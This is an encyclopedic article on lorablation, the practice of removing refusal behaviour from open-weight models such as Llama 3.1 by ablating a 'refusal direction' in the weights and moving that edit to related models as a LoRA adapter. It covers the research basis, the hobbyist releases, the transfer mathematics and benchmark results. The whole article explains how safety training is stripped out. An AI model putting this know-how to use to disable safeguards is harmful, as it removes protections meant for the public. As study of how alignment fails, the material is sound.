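# Lorablation: carrying the removal of refusals from one open-weight model to another with a LoRA adapter

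## From a finding about refusal to an edit of the weights (to June 2024)

Lorablation is a way to make an open-weight language model stop refusing requests. Someone edits one model's weights to remove its refusals, saves that edit as a small separate file, and adds the file to a related model. Maxime Labonne coined the word in the summer of 2024, in the model card for *Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-lorablated*, and credited the method to grimjim, a user of Hugging Face, the website where most people share AI models. The name combines two older terms, LoRA, a compact way of storing a change to a model, and "abliteration", the edit that removes the refusals.

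A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model such as Meta's Llama 3, which came out in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (8B and 70B). Before release, developers usually give such a model safety training, which teaches it to decline requests it classes as harmful. Here, "refusal" means that trained behavior. A company that runs a model on its own servers can also filter requests and close accounts. Those controls don't apply to a downloaded model, and its new owner is free to change the weights that produce refusal.

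The edit depends on how a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, updates its internal state. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector x of several thousand numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer reads x, computes a result t, multiplies t by a matrix W, and adds the product to x, giving x + Wt. Many researchers suspect that models represent concepts as directions in this vector space, so that the component of x along a given direction measures how strongly the concept is present.

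LoRA ("low-rank adaptation"), which Edward Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, leaves a large weight matrix W unchanged and stores the change to it as a product BA of two thin matrices. Their shared width is the adapter's rank, the maximum number of independent directions the change can use. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-16 adapter for it holds 131,072. The user can keep the adapter separate from the model or add it to the weights permanently. Task arithmetic, which Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues described in 2022, subtracts a model's original weights from its fine-tuned weights. Adding the difference to another model of the same shape often gives that model the new behaviour, and subtracting it often removes the behaviour.

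### The refusal direction

The scientific basis of abliteration is a paper of June 2024. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open-weight chat models of 1.8B to 72B parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and recorded the residual stream just after the end of the request, where the model is about to begin its answer. Then they subtracted one average from the other:

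r = mean(x on harmful requests) − mean(x on harmless requests)

This "difference in means" gives one candidate vector for every layer and token position. The researchers tested the candidates on 32 more requests of each kind. Among those that induced refusal when added and barely changed the model's output on harmless requests when removed, they chose the one whose removal suppressed refusal most. They excluded the last fifth of the layers, where a direction might represent only the opening words of a refusal, such as "I cannot". The refusal direction, r̂, is the chosen vector scaled to unit length.

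To remove it while the model runs, one subtracts from every residual-stream vector its component along r̂:

x′ = x − r̂r̂ᵀx

With this intervention in place, the models answered most of the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a public test set. They had previously refused nearly all of them. Adding r made the models refuse harmless requests too. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B declined, saying that yoga could be dangerous. Together, the two results support the paper's claim that the direction r causes refusal.

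The same removal works as a permanent edit. For each matrix W that writes to the residual stream, replace W with

W′ = W − r̂r̂ᵀW

To prove the equivalence, suppose the vector x arriving at a layer has no component along r̂. The layer adds Wt. Removing the r̂ component from the sum leaves x + Wt − r̂r̂ᵀWt, which equals x + W′t, the result a model with the edited matrix computes without a separate removal step. The supposition holds at the first layer if the embedding matrix, which turns tokens into their starting vectors, has the same edit, and it then holds at each later layer. The proof therefore requires the edit in every writing matrix and in any bias added to its output. Young (2026) notes in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* that in architectures that normalise a layer's output before adding it to the stream, part of the removed direction gets through anyway.

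The edit subtracts r̂(r̂ᵀW) from each matrix W that it changes. This term is a single column multiplied by a single row, so its rank is one. The change to each matrix therefore already has the form of a LoRA adapter of the lowest possible rank.

Arditi and colleagues compared the edited models with other jailbreaks on 159 requests from HarmBench, a benchmark with its own classifier for judging whether an answer complies. HarmBench's rules require each model's default system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the user's message. Anyone who has the weights can leave that prompt out, so the researchers tested with and without it.

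| Edited model | Compliance with default system prompt (%) | Compliance without system prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 22.6 | 79.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.4 | 62.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0 | 79.2 |

With their default system prompts, the unedited Llama 2 models complied with at most 0.5% of the requests and the unedited Qwen models with 7 to 9.5%. Llama 2's default prompt contains long instructions to avoid harmful content, while Qwen's only describes the model as a helpful assistant. This difference in wording does not seem to explain the gap between the edited models, because compliance hardly changed when the researchers gave Llama 2's prompt to the edited Qwen models (75.5% for the 7B model). Across 12 different prompts, edited Llama 2 7B averaged 30.0% compliance (standard deviation 23.3 points) and edited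 Qwen 7B averaged 76.7% (5.9 points). Llama 2 apparently follows system-level instructions more closely, and an instruction to be safe can restore much of the refusal that the edit removed, so an edited model's compliance figure is hard to interpret without the system prompt used.

The edit seemed to reduce general ability only slightly. Edited Llama 3 70B scored 79.8 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 79.9 before, and 90.8 against 91.2 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On tests of this kind, only Qwen 7B and Yi 34B declined by more than noise. However, all 13 models did worse on TruthfulQA, which asks about misconceptions and conspiracy theories, by 1.0 to 5.9 points. The researchers suggest that its questions are close to the kind that models refuse. They estimate that the computing needed to edit a 70B model costs under $5. Unlike earlier fine-tuning attacks, the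 method needs no examples of harmful answers.

They called the paper an existence proof and acknowledged that the vector they named the refusal direction might instead represent "harm" or "danger".

### One direction or several

Later criticism was mostly about the word "single" in the title. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for refusal directions by gradient descent, the optimisation method also used to train the models, instead of averaging activations. In Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, they found cones of directions with up to five dimensions, in which any direction they sampled could in principle switch refusal on or off. However, as the cones gained dimensions, more of the sampled directions worked poorly, especially in small models.

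The directions in a cone might still all belong to one mechanism. To test this, the researchers looked for directions where removing one leaves the expression of the other unchanged at every layer, a stricter condition than being at right angles. They found several, and in Gemma 2 2B the success rate rose steadily as they removed more of them at once. With four or more, it exceeded the rate for the difference-in-means direction. This is the best evidence for separate mechanisms. One weakness, which the researchers acknowledge, is that they optimised all the directions towards the same target answers, which they had generated using the difference-in-means direction.

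Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) reached a milder conclusion in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*. They studied how safety fine-tuning shifts the representations of Llama 3 8B and found one dominant direction that governs refusal and several smaller ones that strengthen or weaken it. The smaller directions represent features such as role-playing and hypothetical narrative.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, February 2026) examined refusals in general, not only refusals of harmful requests. It computed separate directions for 11 kinds of non-compliance, including hate speech, requests for professional advice, incomplete questions and tasks beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6 (1 would mean identical), and a few were close to perpendicular. Yet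 adding any of the 11 to the residual stream had almost the same effect on how often the model refused, even for harmless requests. The choice of direction changed how the model refused, with responses ranging from a legal disclaimer to a curt expression of confusion.

Removing directions, the step that matters for abliteration, gave less uniform results. On a pooled set of requests that Llama 3 8B had refused, removing the general safety direction turned only 14.1% into non-refusals, while removing a direction averaged over all 11 kinds turned 69.5%. In Gemma 2 9B the figures were 1.8% and 81.1%. The low figures seem inconsistent with the same paper's statement that removing the safety direction makes safety refusals collapse. The averaged direction is still a single vector, so a rank-one edit can remove many refusals, but how many depends on which requests went into the average.

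*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) reports that one direction was enough to suppress refusals of harmful requests in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B, and that adding more directions helped little. One direction was still enough when the prompt told the model to decline harmful queries, so these two models did not show Llama 2's sensitivity to its system prompt. But the same direction had little effect when the model was instructed to refuse every request, and even five directions computed for such refusals did not control them reliably.

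Different kinds of refusal still overlap. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) matched questions a model should decline because it cannot know the answer with questions it should decline for safety reasons. The two refusal directions had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar, and their differences emerged mainly in the upper layers. An edit aimed at safety refusals could therefore also make a model less likely to admit ignorance, although the similarity alone does not prove that it would.

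The edit's effect also varies by model family. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), a single-direction edit cut the refusal rate on held-out harmful requests from 57.5% to zero in an OLMo model and from 100% to zero in a Qwen model, but only from 90% to 47.5% in a Llama model. That experiment edited the matrices of one layer, far fewer than the equivalence proof requires, so the full edit probably has a larger effect on Llama.

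In many chat models, removing one well-chosen direction throughout the network suppresses most refusals of harmful requests. Abliteration relies only on this finding, not on the stronger claim that refusal *is* one direction, which has not held up. Young points out that even if a model represents refusal in several dimensions, it does not follow that an edit must remove several.

### Abliteration

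Before the paper was finished, a hobbyist called FailSpy used a preview that the researchers had posted as a blog article to apply the weight edit to Llama 3 70B, and uploaded the result to Hugging Face in May 2024. In the *Llama-3-70B-Instruct-abliterated Model Card*, FailSpy warned that the model might still refuse or lecture and had not been tested extensively. The upload included the refusal direction as a separate file, so that people who already had Llama 3 70B could make the edit themselves without downloading another 70 billion parameters. Sharing the change separately from the model was thus part of the practice from early on, though this file was meant for the same model it came from.

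FailSpy explained the name in the card for a smaller model, *Meta Llama 3 8B Instruct abliterated v3*, which the hosting service Featherless dates to 20 May 2024 (*failspy/Meta-Llama-3-8B-Instruct-abliterated-v3*, 2024). "Abliterated" combines "ablate", the researchers' term for removing a feature, with "obliterated". FailSpy wanted to distinguish these models from the "uncensored" ones that others had made by fine-tuning, a method that FailSpy thought disturbed more of the original model.

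Labonne brought the technique to a wider public on 13 June 2024 with a Hugging Face tutorial, *Uncensor any LLM with abliteration* (2024), which adapted FailSpy's code. Labonne demonstrated it on Daredevil-8B, a model Labonne had made by merging others. It had the highest MMLU score in the 8B class of a public leaderboard. The edit removed the refusals but lowered the model's scores on every benchmark Labonne ran, whereas the losses in the research paper were near zero. The way the direction was chosen may partly explain this. Labonne picked it by reading the model's answers to four harmful requests, while Arditi and colleagues had screened out any direction that disturbed answers to harmless ones. They also had not studied merged models such as Daredevil-8B.

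Labonne then trained the edited model further with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of better and worse answers. The training took just under seven hours on six GPUs and recovered most of the lost performance, except on GSM8K, where the score did not improve. Labonne released the result as NeuralDaredevil-8B-abliterated and recommended it to people who did not need the original's restrictions. In the tutorial's conclusion, Labonne adds that abliteration "demonstrates the fragility of safety fine-tuning and raises ethical considerations", but does not specify those considerations.

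## How the edit was moved from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 (July and August 2024)

Meta released Llama 3.1 on 23 July 2024, three months after Llama 3. Meta's *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024) focused on a new 405B model, but the release also included upgraded 8B and 70B models, which could handle much longer texts, more languages and external tools. Meta had improved the data for both pretraining, where a model learns from a huge body of text, and post-training, where it learns to follow instructions and to refuse. FailSpy's abliterated models were versions of Llama 3, so people who wanted Llama 3.1 without refusals had to abliterate it from scratch or find a way to reuse the old edit.

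Within two days, Labonne had abliterated the new 8B model in the ordinary way, and grimjim had transferred the edit to it with an adapter. The Featherless listing for Labonne's model, *mlabonne/Meta-Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-abliterated* (2024), gives 24 July as its publication date. The listing for grimjim's, *grimjim/Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-abliterated_via_adapter* (2024), gives 25 July.

### From grimjim's 8B model to Labonne's 70B

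grimjim had done the groundwork before Llama 3.1 came out. FailSpy's abliterated Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's original only by the edit, so subtracting the original's weights left the edit alone. grimjim, in *Llama-3-Instruct-abliteration-OVA-8B*, called the result an "Orthogonalized Vector Adaptation" and suggested that it could in principle be added to other models fine-tuned from Llama 3 8B Instruct, the chat version of the model. In this form the edit still took up as much space as a full 8B model. For a second upload, *Llama-3-Instruct-abliteration-LoRA-8B*, grimjim extracted the same change as a LoRA adapter of rank 32.

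Llama 3.1 was less closely related to Llama 3 than the models grimjim had suggested, because it had its own pretrained version and its own post-training. grimjim added the adapter to it and wrote in *Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-abliterated_via_adapter* that the result "appears to work", which implied "significant feature commonality" between the two versions. grimjim based this claim on informal use of the model and did not measure the features.

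Labonne opened a discussion thread titled "Nice work!" under grimjim's model and repeated the procedure at 70B. The upload history of *Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-lorablated* begins on 3 August 2024. In the model card, Labonne shortens "LoRA-abliterated" to "lorablated" and thanks FailSpy for the abliterated 70B donor. Labonne contributed the name, the larger scale and some work on choosing the adapter's rank, but grimjim had discovered that the edit survives a change of model version.

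### Why the donor and the recipient were the same size

With lorablation, grimjim carried the edit from one 8B model to another, and Labonne later did the same between two 70B models. Labonne had to extract a new adapter from a 70B donor, because grimjim's adapter was of no use at that size. People often describe lorablation as a way to carry an edit from a small model to a larger one, perhaps because the recipe was used on the small pair first.

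An adapter made for the 8B model cannot be added to the 70B model because their matrices have different shapes. For each matrix it changes, an adapter holds a product BA with the same number of rows and columns. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the 8B model has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per token, while the 70B model has 80 layers and a stream of 8,192. A matrix with 4,096 rows cannot be added to one with 8,192, and 48 of the larger model's layers have no counterpart in the smaller one. The refusal direction cannot be reused either, because a list of 4,096 numbers does not specify a direction in a space of 8,192 dimensions.

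*Cross-LoRA* (2025) proposes a way round this. It maps the main directions in one model's weights to those in another's and uses the mapping to convert the adapter, which lets adapters move between families such as Qwen, Llama and Gemma. The paper states in its introduction that an adapter trained on one model can't be applied directly to another without retraining. That is too strong as a general rule, since grimjim had done it a year earlier with two models of the same shape. Matching shapes only make it possible to add the adapter, though, and whether the result is useful depends on the values in the matrices.

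### What the recipient receives

The model cards offer no mathematical account of why the transfer works, but one follows from the published formula for abliteration. Let W_old be a matrix that writes to the residual stream in the unedited Llama 3, and W_new the matching matrix in Llama 3.1. Abliterating Llama 3 changes W_old by

ΔW = −r̂(r̂ᵀW_old)

The part in brackets is a single row of numbers that shows how strongly each input to the matrix contributes to the refusal direction. Because the edit has rank one, an adapter of any rank can hold it with only rounding errors. Ordinary fine-tuning changes a matrix in many directions, so a small adapter extracted from a fine-tuned model is normally an approximation.

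Adding ΔW to the recipient gives

W_new − r̂r̂ᵀW_old = (I − r̂r̂ᵀ)W_new + r̂r̂ᵀ(W_new − W_old)

where I is the identity matrix. The first term on the right is what a direct abliteration of Llama 3.1 with the same r̂ would produce. The second is the part that the transfer fails to remove. The adapter cancels what the *old* matrix wrote along the refusal direction, so the recipient goes on writing there whatever changed between the two versions.

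For example, suppose the matrices are two-by-two and r̂ = (1, 0). The first row of each matrix then determines its output along the refusal direction.

| Matrix | First row (along r̂) | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 before its edit, W_old | 2, 1 | 0, 3 |
| Adapter, −r̂r̂ᵀW_old | −2, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Llama 3.1 before the transfer, W_new | 2.1, 0.9 | 0.1, 3.2 |
| Llama 3.1 with the adapter added | 0.1, −0.1 | 0.1, 3.2 |
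| Llama 3.1 after a direct edit | 0, 0 | 0.1, 3.2 |

The transfer shrinks the first row's length from about 2.28 to 0.14, roughly 6% of the original. The second row is the same as after a direct edit. The transfer doesn't change what the new version has learned in other directions, and differences between the versions in those directions don't weaken the edit.

Suppose instead that the recipient were an unrelated model of the same shape, with a first row of (−1, 2), which is as long as the donor's (2, 1) but at right angles to it. Adding the adapter would give (−3, 1), which is about 1.4 times longer than before. The recipient would then write more along r̂, and in a pattern that neither model had learned. So the first condition for a successful transfer is that the two versions' weights differ little along r̂ in most of the matrices that matter. A 70B model has 160 such matrices in its layers,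 and what remains along r̂ after the edit can add up or partly cancel across them.

The second condition is that the recipient still refuses along nearly the same direction as the donor. Suppose the weights match so well that the transfer removes r̂ completely, but the recipient's refusal direction has a cosine similarity of c with r̂. The edit then leaves 1 − c² of any signal along the recipient's direction, which is 19% at a similarity of 0.9 and 51% at 0.7. Only experiments can show how much of that signal a model can retain and still stop refusing.

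grimjim's phrase "feature commonality" fits the second condition best. A working transfer is evidence for both, however, because a shared refusal direction would not help if the weights along it had changed a lot. Neither grimjim nor Labonne gives a figure for either quantity in the model cards.

### How closely related the two versions are

Indirect evidence came in 2025 from *Param∆ for Direct Weight Mixing*, in which Cao, Wu and colleagues at Meta tried a more ambitious transfer that would skip post-training altogether. They subtracted the weights of the pretrained Llama 3 from those of its chat version and added the whole difference to the pretrained Llama 3.1. They restricted the method to "homologous" models, which share a tokenizer and have the same numbers of layers, attention heads and dimensions. At 70B, the combined model reached about 95% of the average performance of Meta's own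 Llama 3.1 chat model. On GSM8K it scored 92.3, compared with 1.3 for the pretrained model alone and 95.4 for Meta's chat model.

If such a large change can be moved between the versions, their weights are probably close enough to move a rank-one edit too. This is not proof, because Cao and colleagues measured knowledge, mathematics, coding and similar abilities, but not refusal. Two sets of weights could be similar on average and still differ along one particular direction.

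The same experiments also suggest a limit. On MATH, a harder mathematics benchmark, the combined 70B model scored 49.8, almost the same as the Llama 3 chat model's 50.0 and far below the Llama 3.1 chat model's 66.2. The transferred difference evidently carried what Meta had taught Llama 3 and none of the later improvement. By analogy, an adapter taken from Llama 3 can cancel only the refusal mechanism Llama 3 had. If post-training gave Llama 3.1 a new way of refusing that doesn't use the old direction, the adapter would leave it in place.

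There is some reason to think that the old mechanism carried over. Cao and colleagues compared the weight changes that post-training had made in each version and found them notably similar, which they attribute to shared training data. They found almost no similarity between the changes in Llama 3.1's chat model and those in a reasoning model that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had trained from the same Llama 3.1 8B base, so sharing a base was not enough to make the changes similar. If Meta also reused much of its safety data, both versions may have learned to refuse in similar ways, but the paper does not examine the safety data separately.

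Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, ran an experiment closer to lorablation. Like Labonne and grimjim, they added weight changes to a chat model that had already been through post-training, whereas Cao and colleagues started from a pretrained model. They trained the Llama 3 8B chat model further in each of three languages and added each resulting weight change to the Llama 3.1 8B chat model. On a multilingual test of knowledge, the Llama 3.1 model's score rose from 27.7 to 43.2 in Turkish, matching the Llama 3 model trained on Turkish, and from 27.6 to 32.3 in Malagasy. Its score in Sinhala fell slightly, from 33.0 to 32.3, but it had already scored higher than the Llama 3 model trained on Sinhala.

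They also showed that a shared shape and a shared history aren't enough for a transfer to work. They took five snapshots from the pretraining of one model, OLMo 2 7B, whose matrices had identical shapes, trained each on the same mathematics problems, and swapped the resulting weight changes between them. The final snapshot scored 65.5 on GSM8K before this training. Adding the change from the snapshot just before it raised the score to 77.1, slightly above the 75.5 from direct training, while adding the change from the earliest snapshot lowered it to 19.6.

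Lin and colleagues conclude that transfer works best between models that are close together in a "linearly connected" region, which roughly means that models on the straight line between their weights are not much worse. The drop to 19.6 resembles the failure in the toy example, where the adapter cancels numbers the recipient no longer has. But fine-tuning changes are much larger than an abliteration edit, so a poorly matched refusal adapter might do less damage. Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 seem to be close by Lin and colleagues' standard, since the researchers could transfer post-training between them in both directions.

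### The size of the adapter

Labonne (username mlabonne) published the 70B adapter separately as *Llama-3-70B-Instruct-abliterated-LORA*. The file is 1.67 GB. ggerganov uploaded a converted copy, *Llama-3-70B-Instruct-abliterated-LORA-F16-GGUF*, which is listed at 837 million parameters. The full model has 70.6 billion parameters, or about 141 GB at two bytes each, so the adapter is about 1.2% of its size.

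The edit itself needs only about 4.4 million numbers, roughly 190 times fewer than the adapter contains. A rank-one change to a matrix with m rows and n columns takes m + n numbers. Each layer of the 70B model has two matrices that write to the residual stream, an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix in the attention block and an 8,192 by 28,672 matrix in the feed-forward block. Together they need 53,248 numbers per layer, or 4.26 million for all 80 layers. The embedding matrix accounts for the rest.

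Most of the difference comes from the adapter's rank, which is 64 instead of one. The remaining factor of three comes from the number of matrices covered. A rank-64 adapter that covers every large matrix in every layer, plus one of the two vocabulary matrices, would have 837 million parameters. About two thirds of the file therefore belongs to matrices that only read from the residual stream, which the published edit does not change.

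Labonne reports having "optimized" the rank but doesn't explain what a higher rank improved. If the donor's edit had been a pure rank-one change, the other 63 directions would contain little except rounding errors from storing the weights as 16-bit numbers. If those directions did improve the result, the donor probably differed from the original in some other way.

It is uncertain which donor Labonne used, because the two model cards differ. The card for the merged model lists FailSpy's version 3.5 of the abliterated Llama 3 70B, while the card for the adapter, *Llama-3-70B-Instruct-abliterated-LORA*, lists FailSpy's first version. The adapter card's wording closely matches that of grimjim's adapter card, so the extraction software probably generated both, and an automatic record seems less likely to be wrong. But Labonne may have extracted more than one adapter while experimenting with the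 rank.

The two donors differ enough for this to matter. On Hugging Face, FailSpy describes the first version as having the strongest refusal direction removed from "certain weights", without giving the number of layers. The Featherless summary *failspy/Meta-Llama-3-70B-Instruct-abliterated-v3.5* (2024) states that version 3.5 changes only a single layer. An adapter made from version 3.5 would cancel almost nothing in the other 79 layers, so the recipient would still write along r̂ there. The proof that editing the weights is equivalent to removing the direction throughout the network would not apply. The transfer could still work, but only if refusal in Llama 3.1 70B depended heavily on that one layer.

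## How well the transferred edit works, and when it fails (August 2024 to 2026)

Nobody seems to have published an independent measurement of how often the lorablated Llama 3.1 70B refuses. In the model card, *Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-lorablated*, Labonne calls the model "fully uncensored in my tests" but doesn't describe the tests or say how many requests they included. Labonne adds that the edit's effect on benchmark scores still needs a more rigorous evaluation.

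Users' impressions differed. On 5 August 2024, two days after the first upload, svdvdsv (2024), in *5 second tests show this is NOT uncensored*, complained that the model still refused. The post repeats its title and gives no example. It appeared under the compressed copies of the model, which may behave a little differently from the original. McUH, in *Pretty good for RP*, liked the model for role-play and thought it kept Llama 3.1's intelligence and personality, whereas earlier abliterated models had seemed to lose theirs. McUH still found it "hesitant in extreme cases" unless the prompt pushed it hard. An edit that removed much of the model's refusal but not all would explain both posts, though neither is good evidence.

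A direct edit of the same model gives a rough comparison. *Applying Refusal-Vector Ablation to Llama 3.1 70B Agents* (2024) tested Llama 3.1 70B on 28 harmful tasks, both in ordinary chat and as an agent with software tools. The unedited model refused all 28 requests in chat, but as an agent it refused only seven and completed 18. After the researchers removed the refusal direction, refusals and other failures on the agent tasks fell from ten to two, and performance on harmless tasks fell by a small, statistically insignificant amount. The agent tasks are a weak test of the edit because the unedited model already completed most of them. Still, a direct edit evidently works on Llama 3.1 70B, so if the lorablated version refuses more than a directly edited one, the cause is probably the transfer or the donor.

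### Benchmark scores of the lorablated Hermes 3

Standard benchmark scores exist for a second model that Labonne made in the same way, from Hermes 3, Nous Research's post-trained version of Llama 3.1. According to the upload history of *Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-70B-lorablated* (2024), Labonne uploaded the edited 70B version on 16 August 2024. Hermes 3 is a harder case than Meta's chat model because it learned at least some of its refusals from Nous Research's data, and those refusals might not use the direction that Meta's training produced. As evidence that the edit worked, the edited model's card gives one example, in which Hermes 3 declines a question that Labonne considers legitimate and the edited model answers it.

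The scores come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a Hugging Face project that ran the same six tests on many open-weight models. Its automated account, leaderboard-pr-bot, added the edited model's scores to the card in October 2024, in *Adding Evaluation Results*. The account gave the scores of the unedited Hermes 3 70B in a separate post.

| Test | Unedited Hermes 3 70B | Lorablated Hermes 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
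| IFEval (instructions about form, such as word limits) | 30.81 | 71.44 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 54.24 | 52.34 |
| MATH, hardest level | 22.89 | 13.82 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 17.11 | 13.20 |
| MuSR (reasoning about long stories) | 24.35 | 22.02 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 41.31 | 41.37 |
| Average | 31.79 | 35.70 |

The edited model has the higher average only because of its IFEval score. Over the other five tests, it averages 28.6 and the unedited model averages 32.0. The unedited model's IFEval score is hard to believe, because *Hermes 3 Llama 3.1 70B*, a page that reproduces Nous Research's own results, lists 81.21 for the same model. The leaderboard probably ran the unedited model without the markers that show a chat model where the user's message begins and ends.

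The unedited model's other scores look reliable. The leaderboard rescales multiple-choice results so that guessing earns zero, which turns Nous Research's figures of 37.67 for GPQA and 47.24 for MMLU-Pro into 16.9 and 41.4, almost exactly the leaderboard's own results. The edited model's nine-point drop on MATH is therefore the most worrying result in the table. However, MATH gives credit only for answers in an expected form, so if the leaderboard used chat markers only for the edited model, the format alone could have lowered its score. Checking this would require running both models in the same format. None of the six tests measures refusal.

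It is uncertain which edit the scores describe, because the model card's text and metadata disagree about the adapter. According to the text, Labonne extracted it by comparing an abliterated Llama 3.1 with an ordinary Llama 3. Such an adapter would contain part of the difference between the two versions as well as the edit that removes refusals. The metadata instead list the adapter that Labonne had taken from Llama 3 and used for Llama 3.1 70B.

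Other people reused that adapter. *nbeerbower/Llama-3.1-Nemotron-lorablated-70B*, a hosting company's page, describes adding it to Nvidia's Nemotron version of Llama 3.1 70B and calls the result uncensored, but gives no measurements of refusals. The 8B lorablated Hermes 3 may have informal scores, because isr431 asked in *Model Request* for it to be added to a community leaderboard that tests how willing models are to answer.

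### A partial failure, and what may have caused it

The most informative result comes from SuperNova-Lite, an 8B model that Arcee AI made from Llama 3.1 by distillation, training it to imitate the outputs of Meta's larger 405B model. In *Llama-3.1-SuperNova-Lite-lorabilterated-8B*, grimjim added the same adapter that had appeared to work on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and judged the result "partially successful". The model complied more often when a request was framed as hypothetical or as role-play, but otherwise "baseline safety appears intact".

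grimjim's hypothesis is that distillation passed on additional safety behaviour from the larger model, encoded differently from the refusals that FailSpy had removed from Llama 3. In terms of the two conditions for a successful transfer, the second one failed: the recipient no longer refused along nearly the same direction as the donor. This is plausible. The 405B model had its own post-training, and a student that imitates its refusals need not represent them as Llama 3 8B did.

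But a failure of the first condition would also explain the result. Distillation may have changed what SuperNova-Lite's matrices write along the old refusal direction, r̂, so that the adapter left a remainder there even if the model still refused along r̂. A direct edit could distinguish the two explanations because it leaves no remainder. If SuperNova-Lite still refused afterward, it would have to be using another direction. grimjim doesn't report such an experiment.

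The greater compliance in role-play also does not show whether some of the refusal signal remained along r̂ or the model's refusal direction had rotated partly away from r̂. Pan and colleagues had found that role-play and hypothetical framing correspond to smaller directions that strengthen or weaken refusal. Such a framing might more easily overcome a refusal signal that the adapter had weakened, and the signal could be weaker in either case.

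grimjim also calls the partial success "proof of a common model ancestry" between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. It is evidence of that, since an adapter is unlikely to reduce refusals in an unrelated model by cancelling the right values. "Proof" is too strong, because an edit can also make a model refuse less by damaging it, and grimjim gives no benchmark scores that would rule this out. The comparison with Llama 3.1 8B likewise depends on one person's impressions of two models. At least the person and the adapter were the same in both cases, which makes the contrast more useful than two strangers' posts about the 70B model.

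### How far apart two models can be

Lin and colleagues provide the best controlled evidence on how closely related two models must be. They subtracted the weights of the pretrained Llama 3 8B from those of its chat version and added the difference to the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B. Its IFEval score rose from 36.4 to 83.3, slightly above the 80.5 of Meta's own Llama 3.1 chat model. Its GSM8K score rose from 56.6 to 79.8, against 86.5 for Meta's model, while its score on MMLU, which measures knowledge, fell slightly from 66.8 to 65.1. The reverse transfer also worked. Adding the Llama 3.1 difference to the pretrained Llama 3 raised its IFEval score from 34.5 to 76.6, matching the Llama 3 chat model.

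The study did not test refusal or its removal. The difference between a pretrained model and its chat version includes the effects of safety training, so the combined models presumably also learned to refuse.

Linear connectivity, the condition to which Lin and colleagues attribute successful transfers, has a simple formal definition. Let A and B be the weights of two models of the same shape. The models on the straight line between them have weights

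(1 − α)A + αB, for α between 0 and 1

A and B are linearly connected if the error of these intermediate models stays about as low as that of A and B themselves. If the error rises sharply in the middle, the two models have probably arrived at different solutions, and a weight in one of A's matrices may not have the same function as the weight at the same position in B's.

This matters because the effect of a weight change Δ depends on the weights W it is added to. For a small change, the effect on a measured behaviour f is approximately ∇f(W)·Δ, where the gradient ∇f(W) describes how f depends on each weight. The same Δ therefore has the same effect on two models only if their gradients have the same component along Δ. Linear connectivity makes this more likely but does not guarantee it.

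The five snapshots of OLMo 2 7B show how abruptly a transfer can stop working. The first three snapshots came from general pretraining and the last two from a later stage with higher-quality data. Each row below gives the GSM8K score of the final snapshot after adding the weight change from one earlier snapshot's mathematics training.

| Source of the added change | Final snapshot's score on GSM8K |
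|---|---|
| None | 65.5 |
| Snapshot 1, early in general pretraining | 19.6 |
| Snapshot 2, midway through general pretraining | 17.3 |
| Snapshot 3, end of general pretraining | 70.3 |
| Snapshot 4, midway through the later stage | 77.1 |

A change from the end of general pretraining still helped, but one from the middle did severe damage. Changes from the last two snapshots did almost nothing for the first three, partly because those early snapshots were weak at mathematics. Even the most helpful transferred change left them 20 to 26 points below direct training. After further training on the mathematics problems, the damaged final snapshot rose from 19.6 to 78.6, above the 75.5 from direct training alone.

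Lin and colleagues seem to infer connectivity from which transfers worked, rather than by testing models along the line between two snapshots. The pattern could have another cause, such as the greater ability of the later snapshots. It is still relevant to SuperNova-Lite, which began as Llama 3.1 8B and probably stayed much closer to it than an early OLMo snapshot is to a late one. General distance between the weights is therefore unlikely to explain grimjim's partial failure. A change specific to refusal, either in the weights along r̂ or in the direction itself, would explain it better.

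### Moving refusal removal to a different architecture

A newer technique can transfer refusal removal from a small model to a larger one, which lorablation cannot do. *Universal Refusal Circuits Across LLMs* (Cristofano, 2026) tested it on eight pairs of models of different sizes, most of them from different families. A transfer from Qwen3-VL 2B to Ministral 3 14B cut the larger model's refusal rate from 98% to 2%, while its GSM8K score fell only from 78.1 to 77.9. In the two same-family pairs, refusals fell to zero. The weakest result was a drop from 95% to 14%, in a transfer from an 8B Qwen model to a 3B Ministral model.

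Cristofano's method transfers a description of the refusal direction instead of an adapter. It represents the donor's direction as a mixture of 20 concepts, including deception and legal language, and builds a new direction from the recipient's own representations of the same concepts. Unlike an adapter, the mixture can apply to a model of any size, and the recipient's weights don't have to resemble the donor's. Refusal must be composed of similar concepts in both models, which is a looser form of lorablation's second condition.

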